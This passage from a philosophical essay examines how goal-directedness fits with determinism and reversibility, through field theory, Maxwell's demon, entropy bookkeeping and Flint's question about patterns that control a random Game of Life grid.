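However, this openness depends on which states we group together. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, asks when a detailed rule and a coarse-graining together produce a well-defined coarse rule. He says the two levels "mesh" when this happens, and stresses that a failure to mesh need not be a problem or a mystery. Redefining the coarse states can sometimes make the levels mesh. In the example, the sum of the distance and the wheel's position stays even in history A and odd in history B. If we split each coarse state according to whether this sum is even or odd, every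 coarse state before the dodge has only one successor, so the openness disappears even though nothing in the creature has changed.

List can reply that some groupings are better than others. We explain behaviour well in terms of beliefs and aims, and when we do, we treat agents as having options. If such explanations are indispensable, we have reason to accept that the options are real. Nothing in the creature's aims, moreover, corresponds to the sum of a distance and a wheel position. This reply gives a good reason to prefer the first description when explaining what the creature is doing. But a die about to be thrown also has six possible results on any useful coarse description, and nobody thinks the die has options, so coarse openness, though real, is too common to make something an agent.

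It also doesn't meet Steward's requirement that the agent's complete situation leave open what the agent does, which only indeterminism could satisfy. The wheel's position determined the dodge before the glider arrived.

In both histories the creature ends up out of the glider's way, and for goals this matters more than how the histories differ. If the creature had dodged left in every detailed state, it would have had fewer possible futures on List's account, but avoiding the glider would have been just as much its goal. If the coarse state "glider arriving" also included a detailed state in which the creature's motor had jammed, it would sometimes lead to a collision. The coarse state would then not guarantee success, even though every detailed state determines one result.

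### Freedom from a field

Babcock and McShea, who consider their view close to List's, think the choice between giving up goals and finding a gap in determinism is a false dilemma. The ancient Epicureans chose the second option and proposed that atoms sometimes swerve. Babcock and McShea suspect Mayr's talk of programs served a similar purpose by leaving room for a little chance. They regard this as looking for an unnecessary loophole in natural law.

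Babcock and McShea's first reason is that freedom is always freedom *from* something in particular, such as debt or tyranny. A thing free from all constraints would have no properties, since its own nature would constrain it too. Their second reason is based on the example of a helium balloon drifting around a room. Suppose that physical laws determine every collision of the helium atoms and every movement of the balloon. The balloon's drifting determines roughly where the atoms are on average, but inside it they move almost independently of where it is going. Babcock and McShea therefore say that the atoms are free with respect to the balloon.

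Babcock and McShea generalise this in what they call field theory. A field is a physical structure that is larger than the things inside it and influences them wherever they are within it. A nutrient spreading through a pond forms a field that guides a bacterium towards higher concentrations, and the sound of a ship forms one that guides a torpedo. They call this guidance *upper direction*, in contrast to lateral direction, which comes from things of about the same size, as when two billiard balls collide. Because a field extends over a large area, it can guide something from many starting points, which explains plasticity, and guide it again after it is knocked off course, which explains persistence. They treat plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

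Something is free, in their sense, to the extent that it moves independently of a particular field. They distinguish three sources of this freedom:

- **Lateral freedom** comes from encounters with things of a similar size. A grain of sand can turn a bacterium away from its food, and kelp can snag a torpedo.
- **Field-overlap freedom** comes from another field. A beach ball floats down a river until the wind blows it upstream, which makes it partly free of the river.
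- **Autonomous freedom** comes from fields inside the thing itself. A self-driving car follows a route that satellite navigation provides, but its own sensors and computer steer it around potholes.

A bacterium also has some autonomous freedom. It swims in straight runs separated by tumbles. The nutrient field makes it lengthen the runs that happen to take it towards food, but its internal machinery produces the tumbles and the direction of each new run. Human choices are far more complicated, but Babcock and McShea describe them as having the same structure. For example, an advertisement encourages someone to buy, but the person's own wants lead them to leave the shop without buying anything.

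Behaviour can look free at a lower level and random at a higher one, even if all of it is determined. The car's swerves seem pointless to someone who knows only its destination, but they make sense to anyone who can see the potholes. Babcock and McShea also borrow Dennett's distinction between determining and controlling. The sun's effect on a sunflower is deterministic, but the sun doesn't control the plant, because a passing animal can still push the plant aside.

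This explains how an acorn can fail in a deterministic world. Its development is directed towards becoming an oak, but a squirrel may eat it first, so the outcome is fixed only by the field, the acorn and the squirrel together. Taylor and Dennett hold conditions roughly constant, List holds the agent's coarse state constant, and Babcock and McShea hold the field constant. They each find more than one possible outcome, while Steward finds only one because she holds everything constant.

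Babcock and McShea expect many incompatibilists to complain that they have reshaped the concept of freedom to suit their purposes. The complaint is fair as far as the word "freedom" goes, because they count a bus passenger who is bumped by another passenger as laterally free, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean. But a theory of goals can leave out some of what people want from free will. It has to explain how something can be directed towards an end and still miss it, and independence from a field explains that.

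Babcock and McShea say that goal-directed things must have some freedom, but also that a torpedo travelling straight to its target isn't free. Together, these claims imply that a torpedo stops being goal-directed whenever nothing disturbs it. It would be better to require only that the torpedo *could* depart from its course, in Taylor and Dennett's sense. Babcock and McShea seem to have this in mind when they say that a ball in a tight-fitting tube stops being goal-directed because it can't deviate.

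### Does direction always come from outside?

Babcock and McShea's boldest claim is that direction always comes from a field outside the thing it directs. Without the chemical gradient, a bacterium cannot locate its food, however good its internal machinery. But the gradient provides information about where the food is without determining how the bacterium responds. If the bacterium's machinery lengthened the runs that led away from the food, the same gradient would guide it in the opposite direction. Swapping the torpedo's microphone leads also reversed its steering, although the ship's noise was unchanged. So the goal depends at least as much on the machinery as on the field.

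A cat at an empty mousehole seems an even harder case for the claim, because there is no mouse to produce a field. Babcock and McShea would answer that "outside" is relative. They suggest that wants may be fields in the brain that surround and direct the smaller processes involved in thinking and moving. The cat's desire for a mouse could then be outside its motor system but inside the cat. This saves the claim but weakens it, because a goal can now come from within the animal. They also admit that they are speculating about how such fields are physically arranged in the brain.

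If direction must come from a surrounding field, a closed world as a whole has nothing to direct it. Its parts can still have goals, because one part can surround another. The need for a surrounding field may seem to exclude the Game of Life, where each cell responds only to its neighbours. Babcock and McShea say that determinism and goals really do conflict in a system where *all* causation is lateral. They imagine a car that has no navigation or sensors, only complete instructions for driving between a thousand starting points and a thousand destinations. The first unexpected pothole would throw it off course permanently.

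But a nutrient gradient also consists of molecules that collide with their neighbours, so a field can arise from local interactions. Nothing seems to prevent this in Life. If gliders were more common near a certain region of the grid, a suitable creature could use their frequency to find its way there, and it would have a goal even though the grid's rule is purely local.

It is less clear that the whole grid must lack a goal. Babcock and McShea describe how the thyroid gland and the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, regulate each other through hormones. They call this system goal-directed because it keeps to a steady state, and autonomous because it can run without outside input. A closed world would seem to be goal-directed too if fields inside it directed its parts in the same way and so kept the whole steady. Their principle rules out a closed world that aims at something beyond itself,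 which is impossible anyway, but it doesn't clearly rule out one that maintains itself. Most closed worlds aren't organised like that, and a grid containing only an eater certainly isn't.

The theory also implies that goal-directed systems are very common. A gravitational field surrounds a falling ball and directs it downwards. A ball in a funnel is robust in the same way as the marble in a bowl, so Babcock and McShea accept that it is goal-directed to some degree. Mayr put falling rocks and cooling iron in a separate category of processes that simply follow natural laws, but Babcock and McShea think living and non-living goal-directed systems share one structure.

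The theory softens this result by treating freedom as a matter of degree. The ball has considerable lateral freedom, because bumps in the funnel can deflect it, but almost no autonomous freedom. Yet lateral freedom is a poor measure of how far something pursues a goal, because denting the funnel gives the ball more of it without making the ball better at reaching the bottom. The difference between the ball and the bacterium must therefore come mainly from autonomous freedom, which depends on what is inside a thing. This is awkward for a theory that places the source of direction outside.

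## A gas and a demon: what a closed reversible world allows

Babcock and McShea's theory allows a closed world to have a goal if the fields inside it keep the whole steady. Reversibility makes such a goal much harder to have, because reaching one end from many starting states means mapping many states to one, which a reversible system never does.

### Why the whole can't converge

As before, let *F* be the rule that takes each state to the next, and let *G* be a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters. Now suppose the system is reversible and has finitely many states.

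1. *F* takes different members of *G* to different states, so it produces as many states as *G* contains.
2. All of these states lie in *G*, so between them they make up the whole of *G*. Every member of *G* therefore has a predecessor in *G*.
3. No state has a second predecessor, so nothing outside *G* leads into it.

The basin of attraction of *G* is therefore just *G*. The system can pass through a target state, but it can't arrive at one and stay. Every history of such a system is a loop. With finitely many states, some state must recur, and the first to recur must be the starting state, because any other would have two predecessors.

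In an endless world, a particle that moves one place to the right at every step obeys a reversible rule, yet it eventually passes any point you choose and never returns. But two different starting positions still never lead to the same position at the same step.

Coarse-graining helps only if the target is large. At any step, the number of starting states that have led into a set *T* can't exceed the number of states in *T*. When a gas escapes from a bottle into a sealed room, "spread through the room" includes far more detailed states than "in the bottle", so there is space for all the starting states. A closed reversible world can approach a broad condition like this and stay in it for a very long time, but it can't bring most of its possible starting states to a narrow one.

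### Two bits and a blank memory

A part of a reversible world can do what the whole can't. Take a world of two bits, *x* and *m*, whose rule is to swap them:

| Before (*x*, *m*) | After (*x*, *m*) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The four results are all different, so the rule is reversible. If *m* starts at 0, it ends up holding the old value of *x*, and *x* ends at 0 whatever that value was, so *x* considered alone has converged.

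Suppose that *x* then gets a fresh value and the swap happens again. If *x* was 0 the first time, *m* is still blank and *x* ends at 0. But if *x* was 1, the second swap puts that 1 back into *x*. Ensuring that *x* always ends at 0 requires a new blank bit for each swap, so a row of a hundred blanks is enough for a hundred swaps.

The fresh values can come from inside the world, from a row of bits that serve as disturbances. The world repeatedly swaps *x* with the next disturbance, then with the next blank. If *x* starts at 0 and the disturbances are 1, 0, 1, then *x* goes to 1 and back to 0, stays at 0, and goes to 1 and back to 0. The memory row then holds 1, 0, 1. This world is closed and reversible, its starting state fixes every disturbance, and *x* keeps returning to 0 until the blanks run out.

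The swap happens in the same way whatever *x* is, but a small change adds feedback. The new rule flips *m* if *x* is 1, then flips *x* if *m* is now 1. Repeating either step immediately undoes it, so the rule is still reversible. If *m* starts at 0, an *x* of 1 leaves a record in *m*, which then causes *x* to flip to 0. If *m* starts at 1, the rule instead sets *x* to 1 whatever its initial value, much as swapped microphone leads turn a torpedo away from its target. A reversible system can therefore correct errors, given a supply of memory in a known state.

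### The gas that "wants to shrink"

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, applies this bookkeeping to everything we describe as pursuing a goal. For example, scattered nucleotides become a strand of DNA, and a self-driving car that could have started anywhere in a city ends up at one car park. In both cases, many starting states lead to few final ones, so the system's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, goes down. Physical laws are ultimately reversible, so information about the system's starting state can't disappear. It must move into something we have left out of the description.

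Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being from a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A gas fills two chambers joined by a small hole with a sliding door. The demon opens the door to molecules coming from the right and shuts it to those coming from the left, until all the gas is in the left chamber. Someone who watches only the gas sees it end up there from any starting arrangement. Samengo thinks it is rather accurate to say this gas *wants* to shrink.

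The demon has to observe each molecule before deciding what to do with the door. Charles Bennett showed that, in principle, it can store these observations without using energy if its memory starts blank and is large enough. Erasing the memory takes at least a certain minimum amount of energy per bit. The demon is like the two-bit world, but with one record for every molecule. If we count the demon and its memory as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and the shrinking gas no longer reduces the number of possible states.

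To reach its goal repeatedly, a system therefore needs a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder. An enzyme that helps to copy DNA changes shape when it adds a nucleotide, and it can't add another until something restores its original shape. Animal cells take in glucose, whose molecules are large and ordered, and give off carbon dioxide, water and heat, which can be arranged in many more ways. Samengo says that goal-directed systems need a metabolism in this broad sense, even when they aren't alive.

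### Does every loss of entropy make a goal?

Samengo makes the stronger claim that entropy reduction and goal-directed behaviour correspond one to one, so wherever a system's entropy falls, we can ascribe to it the goal of reaching the narrow set of states it ends in. She does ask for evidence from varied starting states, since a car that has made only one journey might not be steering itself.

A cup of tea passes this test. Whatever its starting temperature between thirty and ninety degrees, it cools to the kitchen's twenty degrees and loses entropy as its heat passes into the air. By her criterion, we can say that the tea has the goal of reaching twenty degrees. She accepts that even a trivial local loss of entropy seems to be enough, and adds that observers don't bother to ascribe a purpose when the source of order is obvious. But that explains why we don't say that tea has a goal, which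 doesn't settle whether it has one.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas handle the tea example better. They call a process *terminal* if it runs until some quantity can't rise or fall any further, as when two magnets pull together or frozen food thaws. Conditions outside the process determine where it stops. A *target-directed* process develops towards a stable value that depends on the system's own organisation. Terminal processes have no conditions of satisfaction, so the tea hasn't failed at anything if someone reheats it in a microwave.

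The demon creates a different difficulty, because the criterion wrongly attributes the goal to the gas. The gas loses entropy, but the demon observes the molecules and works the door. If the demon let molecules through only from left to right, the same gas would collect in the other chamber. Calling the gas the agent is like attributing the goal of staying at twenty degrees to a room rather than to its thermostat. Deacon and García-Valdecasas discuss the same thought experiment and describe the demon's actions as end-directed, which seems right.

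The correspondence also fails in the other direction. People stir coffee to dissolve the sugar faster, clear brush from a stream to let the water through, and chew food to break it up. Deacon and García-Valdecasas point out that these purposeful acts all speed up an increase in entropy. Samengo could reply that, on a coarse description, "dissolved" is a single outcome that sugar lumps in many different places all reach. But on that description, gas escaping into a sealed room would also count as goal-directed, even though it involves no demon or metabolism.

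Her first claim holds only as a condition on one kind of success. If part of a reversible world reliably reaches a narrow target from a wide range of starting states, something else must carry the differences between those states. The two bits, the tea and the cell all meet this condition, so we can't use it to determine which of them has a goal.

### Who draws the boundary

Samengo also concludes that goals depend on observers, because observers decide what to count as the system. In her words, "Components know nothing, observers do." A plant seems to pursue growth because we define the plant as what grows every spring and leave out the dirt on the ground every autumn. Species seem to improve because we leave out the corpses of those that failed.

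She doesn't think observers can ascribe goals however they like. If the demon doesn't work on weekends, someone who believes the gas wants to shrink will make bad predictions on those days. They have to choose between a more complicated model and a less accurate one. Ascribing a purpose is worthwhile when the effort it saves outweighs the errors it causes, which is close to Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance.

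The observer chooses where to draw the boundary, but doesn't decide what follows from that choice. Suppose that *x* could be 0 or 1, *m* is blank, and the two bits are swapped. Entropy falls in a system containing only *x*, rises in one containing only *m*, and stays the same in one containing both. Everyone who draws the same boundary gets the same answer, just as anyone who accepts Ashby's division of a closed system into organism and environment can check whether the organism recovers. Samengo grants part of this when she says that the tree of life develops whether or not anyone interprets it, and that observers are needed only to divide it into agents.

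A stronger version of her view, in which goals don't exist until an observer creates them, leads to a regress. She says observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed, since brains evolved to make useful predictions. The first observer's goal would then need another observer to create it. She places the observer of the self inside the same brain as the self, and admits she can't fully explain how this works. The regress doesn't arise if observers only *select* systems whose workings already determine whether "goal-directed" describes them.

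### Flint's question about a random grid

The counting argument doesn't apply to the Game of Life, because Life isn't reversible. An eater that absorbs a glider needs no blank memory, so entropy in Life can fall everywhere at once.

But some disturbances in Life can't be corrected. Salo and Törmä found a small repeating pattern they named *köynnös*, Finnish for "vine". If köynnös fills an endless grid and someone changes a few cells, the change can never die out, and it spreads left and right by one column at every step. So irreversibility allows states to merge, but doesn't ensure that any particular states will.

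In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asked how much a small pattern in the game could achieve. The example is a grid with 10³⁰ cells along each side. You can arrange a square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells along each side, in any way you like, but you must do so without seeing the remaining cells, which start at random. Could you arrange the corner so that, after a very long time, the whole grid looks like a smiley face?

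Your square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, and a single stray cell can wreck most Life machinery. Flint thought one plausible solution would be to build an AI in the corner, a pattern that gathers information about its surroundings and acts on that information. *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* goes on to propose what he called the AI hypothesis, which applies to physics in general and says that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action recognisably like an AI's. To exclude exploding stars, he required that the pattern be able to produce any simple shape.

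The question needed some repairs:

- Richard Kennaway pointed out in a comment that the rest of the grid might be empty except for a copy of your square in the opposite corner, turned through 180 degrees. The grid would then keep that symmetry for ever, and a smiley face doesn't have it. Flint therefore asked only for success with the great majority of random fillings.
- For any one filling, each arrangement of your square leads to exactly one final state. There are 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ arrangements but 2 to the power 10⁶⁰ states of the whole grid, so you can't reach most of them. This follows from determinism alone. Flint reduced the demand to a simple target and an approximate match.
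- An exact target might include one of the patterns that no earlier state can produce, which is another reason to accept an approximate match.

Several commenters doubted that a solution would have to be an AI. The commenter itaibn argued that a random Life grid settles into much the same mixture everywhere, so one fixed strategy should work across the whole grid. The pattern that carries out the strategy would need very little intelligence, even though finding the strategy might take a great deal. Vanessa Kosoy added that an AI should be able to learn the rules of its world or discover regularities in its surroundings, but here the designer knows both in advance. Richard Ngo mentioned trees and bacteria, which started small and transformed the Earth. Flint replied that he puts them in the same category and had almost called his idea "the life hypothesis".

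That reply makes the hypothesis more plausible but no longer very informative about intelligence. The objection from itaibn is the most important one for goals in general. A pattern could transform an enormous grid by repeating a fixed routine, and like the evoloop it might be robust without correcting any errors. Whether a fixed routine is enough depends on how hard the random region is to clear.

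### Clearing the debris

A random Life grid soon settles into what enthusiasts call ash, a scattering of still lifes and small oscillators. About 2.87% of its cells are alive, according to LifeWiki's *Soup*. Oscar Cunningham, who has experimented with ash, explained in a comment on Flint's essay why it is unlikely to contain a rival. A particular pattern of *n* cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place in a random region, so you expect to find it in a region of *A* cells only if *n* is less than log₂ *A*. For 10⁶⁰ cells, the limit is about 199 cells, or roughly a 14-by-14 square.

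The difficulty is to remove ash without making more of it. Years before Flint's essay, itaibn had started a discussion on a Life forum, *Life inside the game of life*, about whether a self-copying pattern could survive in random surroundings. In itaibn's experiments, a script filled a long diagonal strip at random, let it settle, and then fired gliders into it one at a time from a single spot. The results were mixed:

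- Gliders fired every 200 or every 1,000 steps cut a narrow path, in some runs 10,000 cells long. At 200 steps, it took about twenty gliders to lengthen the path by one cell.
- Gliders fired every 30 or every 100 steps seemed not to work, and neither did odd intervals.
- Alternating between two neighbouring lanes, a thousand gliders at a time, at first seemed to cut a wider path. Further tests showed that it didn't.
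- Eaters and similar objects sometimes blocked the stream. An early estimate had put the first eater 2.6 million cells away, but blockages turned out to be far more common than that.

Cunningham later fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it created. The result was a "stalagmite of ash", and another commenter had seen the same thing in a similar experiment with glider guns.

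One contributor to the forum discussion thought that no cleaning method would be foolproof, but that it wouldn't have to be, because a self-copying pattern spreads if it fails less than half the time. The contributor imagined a machine that tests each cell of a building site with a small reaction that sends back a glider if the cell is empty. If no glider returns on time, the machine resumes clearing and then tests again. Someone could still design debris that sends back a false signal.

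Unlike the eater and the evoloop, this machine would have a part that responds to the difference between the site as it is and the empty site it needs, and that keeps working until the difference is gone. Flint's hypothesis is therefore partly right. Ash is varied enough that a pattern may need to check its results, although checking requires much less than an AI. A routine that reliably cleared ash without checking would refute even this weaker version of the hypothesis.

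Dave Greene, a Life enthusiast, commented on Flint's essay that there had been much progress in the year after it appeared, and linked to experiments from October 2021. He said, in effect, that the technology was not entirely proven, but that a workable cleaner looked much more likely than before. He thought a very slow builder of smiley faces might succeed more than 99% of the time. LifeWiki leaves open whether a self-copying pattern could survive running into ash, so the control question remains unanswered for Life.

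### The same task under a reversible rule

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, commented on Flint's essay that reversibility makes the task impossible on average. However well it is engineered, a pattern can succeed only if its surroundings meet some condition, such as being sparse.

To see why, take a reversible grid of 100 cells, each live or dead, and suppose you control ten of them. The other ninety can start in 2⁹⁰ ways, about 10²⁷, and each leads to a different final state because the grid is reversible. Only one state matches your target exactly, and another hundred differ from it in a single cell. So however you set your ten cells, at most 101 of the 10²⁷ starting arrangements of the other ninety can end within one cell of the target.

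Flint explained the second law of thermodynamics in a similar way. Few states of a world have short descriptions, and a huge number have only long ones. If two different states never turn into the same state, there aren't enough simple states for the complicated ones to turn into.

If the surroundings are known to be sparse, with at most one of the ninety cells live, there are only 91 possible fillings, and the count no longer rules out success with all of them. The empty cells serve the same purpose as the demon's blank memory. In the terms of a commenter called Ben, whatever an agent finds around it can be fuel, which ends up disordered, or canvas, which ends up ordered, but usually not both.

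When Flint asked for a reversible automaton to experiment with, Cunningham suggested one called Critters. Its rule divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells and treats each block according to its number of live cells:

- With two live cells, the block stays as it is.
- With none, one or four, every cell in the block changes to its opposite.
- With three, every cell changes to its opposite and the block then turns through 180 degrees.

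At the next step the division shifts by one cell diagonally, so that each new block overlaps four old ones. Each of the sixteen possible blocks has a different result, which makes the rule reversible. After each step, a block has as many live cells as it had dead ones before, so after two steps a finite grid has as many live cells as it started with.

Critters is a fairer test than Life of what goal-directed patterns can do in a world like ours, because it is reversible and has conservation laws, which Christiano thought were the features of our physics that mattered most here. Cunningham noted that anything that copies itself in Critters would therefore need a source of food. A cleaner in Life could destroy the ash in front of it and leave nothing behind, but in Critters it would have to put the debris somewhere, and it could keep clearing only while it had orderly space left to fill.
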